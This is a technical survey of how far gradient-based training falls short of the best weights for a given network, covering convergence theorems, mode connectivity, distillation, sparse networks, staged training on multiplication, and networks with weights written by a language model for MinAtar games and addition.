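The strongest favourable theorems concern overparameterised networks. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, proved that almost all local minima are global if one hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. The theorem also requires that later layers do not get wider, that the loss is squared error, and that the activation function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that sigmoid and tanh have but ReLU lacks.

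For one hidden layer the reason takes a few lines. Let eᵢ be the network's error on example i and φⱼ(xᵢ) the output of hidden unit j on that example. The gradient with respect to unit j's output weight is proportional to

Σᵢ eᵢ·φⱼ(xᵢ)

At any minimum of the loss, this sum is zero for every unit. With n examples, that gives at least n equations in the n unknown errors, and if n of the equations are independent, the errors must all be zero. A ReLU unit that is off on every example contributes only 0 = 0, so the argument can fail if the network has dead units.

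According to Cooper (2021), in *Global Minima of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, the global minima of a network with n weights and d training examples usually form a surface of n − d dimensions when n is larger than d. For example, in Goodfellow and colleagues' two-weight model y = w₁w₂x, with the single training example (1, 1), the global minima form the one-dimensional curve w₁w₂ = 1.

Neither result guarantees that gradient descent gets there. Several groups have proved that it does for very wide networks. Suppose that K is the matrix whose entry for examples i and j measures how much a gradient step on one changes the output on the other. For small steps, the list of errors e changes as

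new e ≈ (I − ηK)·e

where η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is λ, which must be positive, every step shrinks the errors by a factor of at least about 1 − ηλ. The difficulty is that K changes as the weights move. In a very wide network each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, so K stays nearly constant and the errors shrink to zero.

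Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) gave a proof of this kind in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, for one hidden layer of ReLU units. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, needed much less width for smooth activation functions. The following figures apply the conditions to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, leaving out constant factors:

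| Result | Condition for n examples | Size needed for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hein | one layer wider than n | more than 50,000 units |
| Du and colleagues | width of order n⁶ | about 10²⁸ units |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | number of weights above n² | about 2.5 billion weights |

If the wide layer comes first, Nguyen and Hein's condition requires more than 150 million weights. Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised random labels with fewer than 2 million. Training therefore reaches zero error in networks far smaller than the theorems require, which suggests that the theorems describe a real effect but do not explain it at the sizes people use.

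### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Two networks of the same architecture trained from different random starts usually have very different weights, and the loss is typically high halfway along the straight line between them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend can often avoid this barrier. They held the two trained networks fixed, placed a third set of weights between them, and trained it to lower the average loss along the two straight segments. Training and test accuracy stayed nearly constant along these paths, even for deep residual networks. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* with the chain-of-points method that Gamst and Walker also used.

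Spare units can explain such paths. Suppose that networks A and B have one hidden layer each, and that each uses only half of its units. A path from A to B has three steps:

1. The input weights of A's idle units change to those of B's working units. The output stays the same because the idle units' output weights are zero.
2. The output weights of A's working units fall to zero while those of the new units rise to B's values. The network then outputs (1 − t)·A + t·B, with t going from 0 to 1. For squared error or cross-entropy, the loss of this mixture is never above the larger of the two networks' losses.
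3. The units, now computing B, move to the places they have in B by the same kind of exchange.

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, extended this idea to deeper networks that still work with half the units in each layer removed.

These experiments used networks of realistic size, so they are stronger evidence than most of the theorems. They show that the solutions training finds do not lie in separate basins. They can't show that these solutions are the best ones, because training produced both ends of every path they tested. Gamst and Walker's mostly flat paths, for example, led to much better weights that no training run had found.

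### Why SGD and Adam almost never reach the global minimum

A group around the mathematician Arnulf Jentzen has proved that, outside the overparameterised case, standard training almost never reaches a global minimum of a wide ReLU network. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, proved the first version for networks with one hidden layer and squared error on the whole population. They assume that:

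- the target function is continuous, and the inputs are spread over the whole of a box;
- no weights of the network reproduce the target exactly;
- the hidden units' weights and biases start as independent random numbers, from a distribution that includes values near zero;
- the optimiser leaves a weight alone if its gradient has been zero at every step so far, as SGD, momentum, RMSprop and Adam do.

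If p is the probability that a unit starts off for every input in the box, then for a network with h units

probability of approaching the lowest loss ≤ e^(−hp)

The proof uses dead units, which are off for every input and so have zero gradient. Training never changes them, so a network with one dead unit can compute only what a network with h − 1 units can. Unless the best network with h − 1 units is already exact, the best with h units is strictly better, because the smaller network's remaining error is always correlated with some ReLU unit, and adding that unit with a small output weight lowers the loss. Training can therefore succeed only if no unit starts dead, which has probability (1 − p)^h.

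For a single input between 0 and 1 and standard normal starting weights, each unit starts dead with probability p = 3/8. The chance that no unit starts dead is then 0.9% for ten units and about 4 in 10²¹ for 100. The theorem holds for any training time and any learning rates.

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, proved a version for deep ReLU networks and the training loss. It requires that the inputs all differ and that the network cannot fit the data exactly. Wide enough networks can fit any fixed dataset, so as a network widens, the dataset has to grow too. This proof relies on three dead units in the first layer instead of one. With one hidden layer it is easy to see why three are enough, because three ReLU units can make a narrow spike:

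relu(z + δ) − 2·relu(z) + relu(z − δ)

This is zero except when z is between −δ and δ. If z is a weighted sum of the inputs that equals zero on only one example, a narrow enough spike can correct the network's output on that example without changing its output on any other.

Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, proved a weaker result that covers many more networks. They showed that a fully connected network of any size, if its activation function has a flat stretch, has some chance of never approaching the lowest population loss. The theorem doesn't give a value for that chance, which can be tiny. The chance exists because a whole layer can start dead, which makes the network's output constant. In the one-input example, all ten units start dead about once in 18,000 attempts.

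In very deep, narrow networks, the chance of a dead layer at initialisation approaches 1. Suppose each layer has two ReLU units. A layer after the first is dead if its four weights and two biases all start negative, which has a probability of 1 in 64. A plain network with 300 such layers has at least one dead layer about 99% of the time. Skip connections would carry the signal past it.

### What a dead unit costs

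The theorems prove that there is a shortfall, but not that it is large enough to matter. One dead unit adds at least the difference in loss between the best network with h − 1 units and the best with h, and this difference shrinks towards zero as the network widens.

Suppose the target is x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The best constant has a mean squared error of 0.089, the best network with one unit 0.0011, and the best with two units about 0.00014. For a larger number of units h, the best fit has about h straight pieces and an error of roughly 1/(180h⁴). At 100 units that is about 6 in 100 billion, and losing one unit raises it by only 4%. But about 37 or 38 of the 100 units would start dead, so the lowest error the rest can reach is between six and seven times as high, though still less than 4 in 10 billion.

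Adding 99 dead units to the best network with one unit gives a local minimum of the 100-unit network with a loss of 0.0011. Jentzen and Riekert proved that if a network with h units cannot represent the target exactly, it has local minima with at least h + 1 different losses, one for each number of working units from 0 to h. The worst of these minima has a very high loss, so we cannot tell from the theorem alone how low a loss training reaches.

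For finite data, using the spike to correct the example with the largest squared error lowers the average squared error over n examples by at least a fraction 1/n, because the largest error is at least as large as the average. With 50,000 examples, the guaranteed reduction is 0.002% of the remaining loss.

The number of inputs matters even more. A unit is dead on the whole box only if its bias is negative enough to outweigh all its positive weights combined. This is common with one input, but the lower bound on p in Do and colleagues' proof shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and standard normal starting weights, p is below 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰. The theorem still holds as the width goes to infinity, but no network anyone could build would be wide enough for its mechanism to appear. Real images fill only a small part of the box, so units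 may still be off on all the training images, and a large step can switch a unit off during training. The theorems do not estimate how often this happens.

The problem would also be easy to fix by occasionally checking for dead units and giving them new random weights. An optimiser that does this no longer satisfies the assumptions, because it changes weights whose gradient has always been zero.

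### Good points that are not the best

Jentzen's group doesn't interpret these theorems as showing that training fails. Its explanation for the success of SGD is that training reaches points whose loss is close to the lowest possible one. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, proved this in a simple case. For networks with one input and one hidden layer of h units, they showed that with probability at least 1 − c·h^(−κ), the loss after training time t is at most

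c·h^(−κ) + C/t

Here c and κ are positive constants, and C depends on the random starting weights. The first term shrinks as the network widens and the second as training continues, so a wide network trained from a single random start ends close to zero loss. This landscape still contains many bad local minima, so the theorem shows that training can avoid them.

The assumptions are restrictive. Training changes only the biases, while the weights keep their random starting values, which are drawn from a special distribution. The target must be an increasing function, and for ReLU networks its slope must increase too. The optimiser is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it uses the exact population loss. Ibragimov and colleagues think the restriction to biases would be extremely hard to remove.

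They tested the wider claim with simulations in which every weight was trainable. In one, they trained 300 networks with 5, 20 or 150 hidden units to learn x² + 2x, using 10,000 steps of SGD, and compared their final losses. Other simulations used two or three hidden layers, or Adam. They concluded that training very probably avoids the bad minima and ends near the lowest loss without reaching it. But a smooth curve with one input is among the easiest targets, and Gamst and Walker's sawtooth shows that the conclusion does not hold for every function of one input.

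Neither the favourable nor the unfavourable theorems apply to large language models. The guarantees for wide networks require a network that can fit its training data exactly, but the 2022 language model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The theorems about dead units require a fully connected network with an activation function that is exactly flat somewhere. Transformers have attention layers and skip connections, and many use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which has no flat stretch. No proof rules out bad minima in such a model or shows that training ends in one.

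## Tests where a better solution is already known

When a better function is already known for the same architecture, an experiment can measure how far training falls short of it, which theorems can't do. The sawtooth and the deep plain networks were tests of this kind. In other tests, the better function came from an exact solver, a second network of the same architecture, the same network trained in a different way, or weights written by a program, as with the game-playing networks. The results range from networks that reach the lowest possible loss to networks that get almost every problem wrong.

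### An exact optimum for small networks

*Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems Are Copositive Programs* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to compute the global minimum of the squared error plus weight decay (an L2 penalty) for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

This objective is not convex, but a change of variables makes it so. Each hidden unit is on for some training examples and off for the rest, and a fixed set of examples allows only a limited number of these on/off patterns. With two inputs and no bias, for example, turning a unit's weights through a full circle switches each example on once and off once, so 25 examples allow only 50 patterns. While a unit's pattern stays the same, its output is a linear function of the inputs. One can therefore replace the hidden units with one linear model per pattern, add up the models' outputs, and require only that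 each model's weights produce its pattern. The squared error and the penalty are both convex in these weights, so the problem has no bad local minima. The solution can be converted back into hidden units.

A simple test trains a ReLU network without biases on the examples (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which |x| fits exactly. The objective is half the total squared error plus 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights. Each hidden unit can be active for x = 1 or x = −1 but not both, so each example needs its own unit. The penalty pulls the best output on each example down to 0.99, and the lowest objective is 0.0199, which a network with two hidden units can reach. If both units start with positive input weights, however, neither responds to x = −1, and gradient descent with small steps can't get below about 0.51. Two random input weights have the same sign half the time, so this kind of failure is common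 with two units, but ten have the same sign only about once in 512 attempts.

Sahiner and colleagues used their method to check whether SGD finds the optimum. They drew 25 random points with two inputs each and labelled them with a random network that had 100 hidden units and five outputs. They then trained networks with 10 and 50 hidden units, five times each, until the loss stopped falling. None of the runs with 10 units reached the optimum, but with 50 units the final loss was nearly identical to the optimal loss.

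The failure with 10 units does not by itself show that training missed the best function the network can compute. The exact method finds the best value for a network that is wide enough, and the theorem guarantees that 126 units are enough here (25 examples times five outputs, plus one). A network with 10 units may be unable to reach that value, just as one unit cannot fit both examples of |x|. The gap could therefore come from training, the network's limited width, or both. The success with 50 units is unambiguous, because no network of any width has a lower objective.

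Two other tests favoured SGD. On 60 points arranged in spirals of three classes, a network with 1,000 units trained by SGD matched the exact optimum for every strength of weight decay tested. On 3,000 CIFAR images preprocessed to remove correlations between pixels, a formula gives the optimum directly, and SGD reached the same value. The CIFAR test is easy because the best ReLU network in that special case behaves like a linear one.

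The general method is too slow to run on an ordinary image classifier. Each step takes on the order of nʳ operations, where n is the number of examples and r is the number of independent directions in the inputs. For 1,000 examples and r = 9, that is already about 10²⁷ operations.

### Copying a network of the same architecture

For larger networks, a trained network can serve as the known solution. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". If the two have the same architecture, the teacher's weights are a perfect solution for the student. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often the student and teacher chose the same class, which they call agreement.

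On handwritten digits, a small convolutional network trained to copy its teacher agreed with it on more than 99% of new images once it had learned from enough of the teacher's outputs. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 56-layer residual network agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of the test images, even with the largest set of additional computer-generated images.

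Low agreement on new images might only mean that the student had seen too few examples. Stanton and colleagues therefore looked at agreement on the training images, using a 20-layer residual network. They also replaced batch normalisation, because it can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. The student still failed, and they tested several explanations:

- More training helped only a little. Agreement was 78.95% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. The last 4,000 of those passes added about two percentage points, so reaching 100% at that rate would take more than 30,000 further passes.
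- Replacing SGD with Adam lowered agreement.
- Starting the student from the same random weights as the teacher made no difference. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from different random weights.
- The problem was not specific to residual networks or to small photographs. It also appeared with an older convolutional architecture, on ImageNet, and on film reviews.

The most informative test gave the student a head start. If θₜ stands for the teacher's final weights and θᵣ for random weights, the student started from

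λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled at a high loss, in a different valley from the teacher's. With λ at 0.375 or above, it reached the lowest possible loss and nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. The optimiser can thus reach the perfect solution from a starting point closer to the random weights than to the teacher's, but not from the random weights themselves.

This is a clear shortfall in training loss on a network and dataset that people use in practice, but it does not mean the student was a worse classifier. With a single teacher and few extra images, the student was more accurate on new images than the teacher, and its accuracy fell as it copied the teacher more closely. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which is more accurate than any one of them, closer copying slightly raised the student's accuracy. A close match is the aim of distillation,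 but Stanton and colleagues conclude that in ordinary deep learning "we are saved by not needing to solve the optimization problem well".

### Training a pruned network from scratch

Pruning produces better weights for a network with few connections than training that network from scratch does. In pruning, training starts with all the connections, and a program gradually deletes the smallest weights as training continues. This leaves a sparse network with good weights. For comparison, one can keep the same connections, give them new random weights, and train them from the beginning.

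*The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) compared pruned networks with networks trained from scratch using the same connections. It used ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet, and pruned between 80% and 98% of its roughly 25 million weights. Pruning 80% barely reduced accuracy, and the network that kept 2% of its weights classified 69% of test images correctly. The networks trained from scratch were significantly less accurate and ended with a much higher training loss. Starting them from the pruned network's original initial weights did not help.

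The trouble comes from keeping the connections absent throughout training, not from starting with most weights at zero. Evci and colleagues set the same weights to zero at the start but then let training change all of them, and these networks reached about 76% accuracy, the same as ordinary training.

They also measured the loss along straight lines from the starting weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, but ended these lines at the pruned solution, which SGD had missed. The training loss fell steadily all the way. A downhill path led from the random start to much better weights, but SGD follows the local slope, which took it in a different direction.

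A straight line from the badly trained weights to the better, pruned ones crosses a barrier as high as the loss of an untrained network. Curved paths lowered the barrier but did not remove it. When the curve could also use the deleted connections, Evci and colleagues consistently found paths without a significant barrier. This fits the idea that extra weights help training escape poor solutions, though Evci and colleagues point out that failing to find a path does not prove that none exists.

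The starting weights matter here too. Evci and colleagues mention that Frankle and colleagues closed the gap by starting the sparse network from weights the full network had reached after five passes through the data.

### Fully connected networks that start as convolutional ones

A convolutional network can be rewritten as a fully connected network that computes the same function. Suppose a 3×3 filter slides over a 4×4 image and gives four outputs. A fully connected layer from 16 inputs to four outputs has 64 weights. To reproduce the filter, the layer must have 28 weights equal to zero and the other 36 must be four copies of the filter's nine weights. Ordinary training can adjust all 64 separately.

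d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, converted it to its fully connected equivalent at various points in training, and then continued with all the weights free to change. Test accuracy depended strongly on the starting point:

| Starting point of the fully connected network | Test accuracy |
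|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 55–57.5% |
| Converted from an untrained convolutional network | about 62.5% |
| Converted after about 20 passes of convolutional training | above 72% |

The convolutional network itself reached about 72%, so the fully connected architecture can do at least that well. The results were similar with Adam and with a larger network on CIFAR-100.

Unlike the student and sparse networks, these networks all reached zero training loss. Their shortfall is therefore only on new images, which makes it estimation error. Training from a random start leads to one of the many functions that fit the training images but do worse on new ones.

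Starting close to a convolutional network still had an effect after training could change every weight. In the converted networks, the weights that had started at zero never contributed more than 8% of the layer's total weight size, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the convolutional structure helps mostly early in training, by keeping the network away from poor solutions.

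### Learning to multiply

Long multiplication solves every multiplication problem, but transformers trained only on questions and answers often fail with four-digit numbers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained the same transformer in stages. The model first learned to write out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. For 12 × 34, it would write the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. Training then removed the steps from the left, a few symbols at a time, until only the question and answer remained.

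The finished model answers without writing anything in between. It has the same architecture as a model that trained directly on questions and answers, so its weights are a known better solution for that model. For GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 117 million weights, the results on 1,000 new problems of each size were:

| Digits in each number | Direct training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
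| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

Staged training is easily disrupted because removing a symbol changes the loss suddenly, which upsets the running estimates the optimiser keeps for each weight. Deng and colleagues had to reset these estimates at every stage, and on about 2% of examples they removed a few extra symbols early to smooth the change. Removing symbols twice as fast made the results worse.

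Direct training does better in some larger models. Deng and colleagues quote results for MathGLM, a family of transformers built for arithmetic. Trained directly, the two-billion-weight version solved 95% of four-digit and 90% of five-digit problems. The 100-million-weight version solved 80% and 56%, far more than GPT-2 Small, which is about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

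### Why the middle digits fail

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers. An attention head gathers information from other positions in the text. The training set had 80,800 problems, about 0.1% of the 81 million possible ones. The model solved every test problem after staged training, but only about 1% after direct training. The directly trained model did equally badly on its training problems, so overfitting cannot be the cause. Its accuracy was the same after 60 passes through the data as after 13, and a transformer with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

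To see what the network has to learn, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. The total for column k of the answer is

total(k) = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

The last digit of this total is the answer's digit in column k, and the rest is the carry. For 12 × 34, the totals are 8 in column 0, 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 in column 1, and 1×3 + 1 = 4 in column 2, which gives 408. The digits at either end are easy to compute, but a middle digit is harder because it depends on many pairs of input digits. In a four-digit problem, column 3 depends on ten of the 16 digit products.

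Bai and colleagues found that the directly trained network learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first and column 2 later, but never learned columns 3 to 6. They then changed one input digit at a time to see which output digits responded. The middle digits responded to all the input digits they depend on in the staged network, but not in the directly trained one. The column totals were also much easier to read from the staged network's internal signals. The staged network's first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the products that each column needs.

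They conclude that direct training settles in a local optimum that lacks these long-range dependencies, which are links between an output digit and input digits far away in the text. Knowing only some of the products in a column probably helps little, because one unknown product can change the last digit of the total to almost anything. The loss therefore falls very little until most of the links are in place. Parities cause a similar but more extreme difficulty.

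Bai and colleagues tested the diagnosis by adding a loss term that trains two heads in the second layer to predict the column totals. The same two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. This is strong evidence that the missing links cause the failure, but weaker evidence for a strict local optimum, because a flat loss curve can also mean very slow progress, as it did in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments.

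The success of direct training can also depend on how the numbers are laid out. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a transformer with 4.8 million weights, trained directly on four-digit problems, solves 89% of them with spaces between the digits and 1% without. Without the spaces, the middle columns never converge. The spaces may help by giving the transformer extra positions to store intermediate results. A change of format can therefore largely remove a failure that looks like a fixed limit of direct training.

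Wei (2026) goes further in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the long-range dependency comes from how the digits are laid out, not from multiplication itself. If the products of all digit pairs are placed on a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights that repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours learned to multiply from binary numbers of two to six digits, then answered every test correctly, with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

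This is a good argument about why multiplication is hard for transformers, but it is weak evidence about what training misses in a given transformer, because the small network has a different architecture. The small network's training data also included the correct state of the grid after every step, which gave it more help. Wei notes that another group raised accuracy on five-digit decimal problems from 0% to 99.9% by carefully combining training techniques, such as starting with short problems and reversing the order of the output.

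*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that staged training can learn parities of k bits where direct training fails. The written calculation multiplies the bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, and each stage of training removes one level of written results. A transformer with log₂ k layers learns the parity in log₂ k stages, from a number of examples polynomial in the input length. Gradient methods of limited precision cannot do this when trained only on the final answers. The proof covers a simplified transformer with a special attention pattern and weights rounded after every step.

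### How many examples a network can fit

Another way to look for a shortfall is to count how many examples a network can fit. Linear regression can fit as many examples as it has weights, and people often assume neural networks can too. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They trained a network on a small set of examples, and if it fitted them all, they started again with a larger set. When a run failed, they repeated it three more times from new random weights. The largest set the network fitted perfectly is its practical capacity.

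Stopping training too early would make the capacity look too low, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues required that the gradient be close to zero, that the loss had stopped changing, and that it did not curve downwards in any direction. The last condition rules out ordinary saddle points.

The networks usually fitted far fewer examples than they had weights, but convolutional networks could fit more examples than weights when the images had their true labels, because a rule that works for one cat also works for many others. With random labels they fitted far fewer, but still more per weight than fully connected networks or transformers.

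The number of weights is only a rough guide to how many examples a network can fit, so fitting fewer examples than that does not prove that better weights exist. Comparing optimisers gives better evidence. On true labels, SGD fitted more examples than gradient descent on the full training set did. So for training sets of some sizes, there are weights that classify every example correctly, but full-batch gradient descent did not find them, even though it had ended at what looked like a minimum. SGD lost this advantage on random labels, so the advantage seems to come from finding the regularities in real images rather than from searching better in general.

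Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found signs that standard networks use their weights inefficiently. Networks with 8-bit weights could fit about one randomly labelled example for every four weights, or 32 bits. Ordinary networks, which use 32 bits for each weight, fit fewer examples per bit. Networks also fit many more examples per trained number when only a smaller set of numbers was trained and a fixed random projection turned these into the full set of weights.

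### What width, data and starting point do to the gap

The size of the shortfall in these tests ranges from nothing to almost everything:

| Test | Direct training | Known better result | What closed most or all of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum, 25 points | above the optimum with 10 units | exact optimum | 50 units |
| 20-layer network copying its twin | 83.3% agreement | 100% | starting 37.5% of the way to the twin |
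| ResNet-50 with 2% of its weights | below 69% accuracy | 69% | starting from early weights of the full network |
| Fully connected network on CIFAR-10 | 55–57.5% accuracy | about 72% | starting from a partly trained convolutional network |
| Two-layer transformer, four-digit multiplication | about 1% correct | 100% | staged training, or an extra loss term |

More weights often help an optimiser find a better solution. The full ResNet-50 trains well where its sparse version does not, and in Stanton and colleagues' experiments a 56-layer student matched its teacher almost perfectly on ordinary training images, while a 20-layer student did not. But going from two layers to 12 made no difference on multiplication. Extra weights probably help only if they give the optimiser more changes that lower the loss immediately, and few changes do so for a middle digit of the product.

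The fully connected networks had too few training examples to tell a good function from a bad one. More examples make this easier, but they also make the training loss harder to minimise. When Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 generated images, their 56-layer student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of the training images, and with heavily altered images that agreement dropped to 60%. Despite the worse training loss, the student trained on heavily altered images matched its teacher better on new images than students trained with some milder alterations.

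The starting weights had the most consistent effect. Starting slightly closer to good weights was enough for the sparse, fully connected and copying networks, but reusing the good network's original random weights did not help in any test. Staged multiplication works similarly, because each stage begins with weights that already solve a slightly easier problem.

Gradient descent found every better solution in the table except the exact optimum, with help from extra connections, shared weights or written steps. These tests are therefore evidence against training directly from random weights, and much weaker evidence against gradient-based training in general. The gap could be larger than the table shows for the sparse and fully connected networks, since nobody knows how good their best weights are.

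## Networks whose weights were written without training

In the previous tests, gradient descent itself had usually found the better solution, with some extra help. Weights that involve no training at all are a more independent check on the optimiser, and for simple rules a person can work them out. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive. Let z be twice the number of live neighbours, plus 1 if the cell is alive. The cell should then be alive at the next step when z is 5, 6 or 7, and the expression

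relu(z − 4) − relu(z − 5) − relu(z − 7) + relu(z − 8)

equals 1 for those three values and 0 for all the others. A convolutional network can therefore run the game exactly with four units per cell that share one 3×3 filter. Yet Springer and Kenyon (2021), whom *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* cites, found that networks of the minimal size rarely learn it.

Until recently, this kind of translation took a person or a special compiler. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could do it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules of a game and the architecture of a small network, and it replied with a value for every weight. Astra had no tools, so it could not train the network, run it or correct it after seeing a score. Networks with the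 written weights can then compete with trained networks of the same architecture.

### Three miniature Atari games

The games came from MinAtar, which shrinks Atari games to a 10×10 grid. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and scores by hitting bricks. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and its 20,486 weights correspond to 600 inputs and six possible actions:

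(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486

Takehi and colleagues trained their comparison networks with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The network plays the game, and gradient steps raise the probability of moves that led to more points. PPO limits how much each update can change the network's choices.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute started to repeat the experiment the day after the MIT post appeared, and they report the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. The original scores below are from Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026), and each is an average over 1,000 games.

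| Game | Written by Astra (MIT) | PPO, 500 million steps (MIT) | Written by Astra (replication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 | 26 |

The MIT post's summary compares Astra with networks trained for only 100 million steps. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that when the networks were trained for 500 million steps, Astra was ahead only on Breakout.

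Astra also wrote a network of 1.5 million weights for Go on a 9×9 board, this time with Python. When Astra could not run the network while writing it, the network won 26–43% of games against a PPO network of the same size that had trained on 20.5 million games. When Astra had 50 runs to test its work, its network won 70–79%. The better result therefore came from a kind of search, though one without gradients.

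### How the Breakout network plays

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the MIT Breakout network are not zero, and the network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Goworek and colleagues had two language models work out what it does from its weights and the game's rules. Both gave the same account:

- Two units track which way the ball is moving.
- Four units predict the column where the ball will land, including bounces off the walls.
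- The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. It simply keeps returning the ball, and the bricks get hit along the way.

This takes few weights because the input has a separate number for each cell of the grid. If a ball in column 4 is three rows above the paddle and moving right, it will land in column 7, so a unit for balls moving right can give that cell a weight of 7. If the same unit gives the paddle's cell in column 5 a weight of −5, the sum is 2, and the paddle has to move two columns to the right. The weights this rule doesn't need can stay at zero. Nothing in training keeps them there, and the PPO network that Goworek and colleagues examined uses nearly all of its weights.

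The weights that Astra did set are large. Those into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, whereas the PPO network's largest weight is below 9 and its median weight is 0.08. Large weights make a unit switch between two values instead of responding gradually. For example, tanh(0.08d) is 0.08 when d = 1 and 0.16 when d = 2, but tanh(200d) is 1 to within rounding error in both cases and −1 when d is −1 or −2.

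Each of the two models wrote its reading of the network as a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and matched its average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games. Goworek and colleagues therefore describe the written networks as compiled programs. Astra was probably not recalling a published network, because it could also write networks for mirror-image and upside-down versions of Breakout. These scored 515 on average, while its network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on the same versions.

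### The trained opponent was probably weak

Breakout probably fails the third condition for convincing evidence that training falls short, which is that tuning doesn't explain the failure. The architecture can compute the better function, because Astra wrote the weights for it, and 500 million steps is a generous amount of training. However, Goworek and colleagues cite a tuned PPO by Kong and colleagues (2024) that reached 679.3 on MinAtar Breakout, more than any network Astra wrote. The set-up and scoring may differ from MIT's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but 25 is clearly not the best that PPO can do on this game.

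Reinforcement learning is also a poor test of an optimiser, because PPO learns only from situations that arise in its own play. A network that keeps missing the ball gets little data from long rallies, so a low score may come from poor data rather than a failure to minimise the loss. A cleaner test would train the same architecture to copy the written network's moves, since every game state would then have a correct move to learn from.

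The written weights may not compute the network's best possible function either. Goworek and colleagues asked each language model to write the same strategy as a Python program, and the programs scored higher than the networks. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. A higher-scoring program shows that a better strategy exists, but not that 20,486 weights can compute it. Astra's scores are therefore only a lower bound on what the architecture can do.

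### Hand-set transformers for addition

Addition is a good task for hand-set weights because its exact rule is known. Contests such as AdderBoard in 2026 compare transformers with hand-set weights to trained ones.

The difficult part of addition is the carry. For the column k places from the right, counting from zero, let S be the sum of the parts of the two numbers that lie to the right of that column. A carry enters the column if S is at least 10ᵏ, so

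carry = relu(S − 10ᵏ + 1) − relu(S − 10ᵏ)

For 57 + 68, the tens column has S = 7 + 8 = 15, so the carry is 6 − 5 = 1. The column's total is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, and two more ReLU units remove the ten and leave the digit 2. For the hundreds column, S = 57 + 68 = 125, so the carry is 26 − 25 = 1 and the answer is 125. An attention head can supply S if it gives each digit ten times as much weight as the digit to its right.

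This design fails on long numbers. Near ten billion, standard 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1,024 apart, so a sum of 9,999,999,999 is rounded up to 10,000,000,000 and produces a false carry. Anyone who sets weights by hand has to allow for such rounding.

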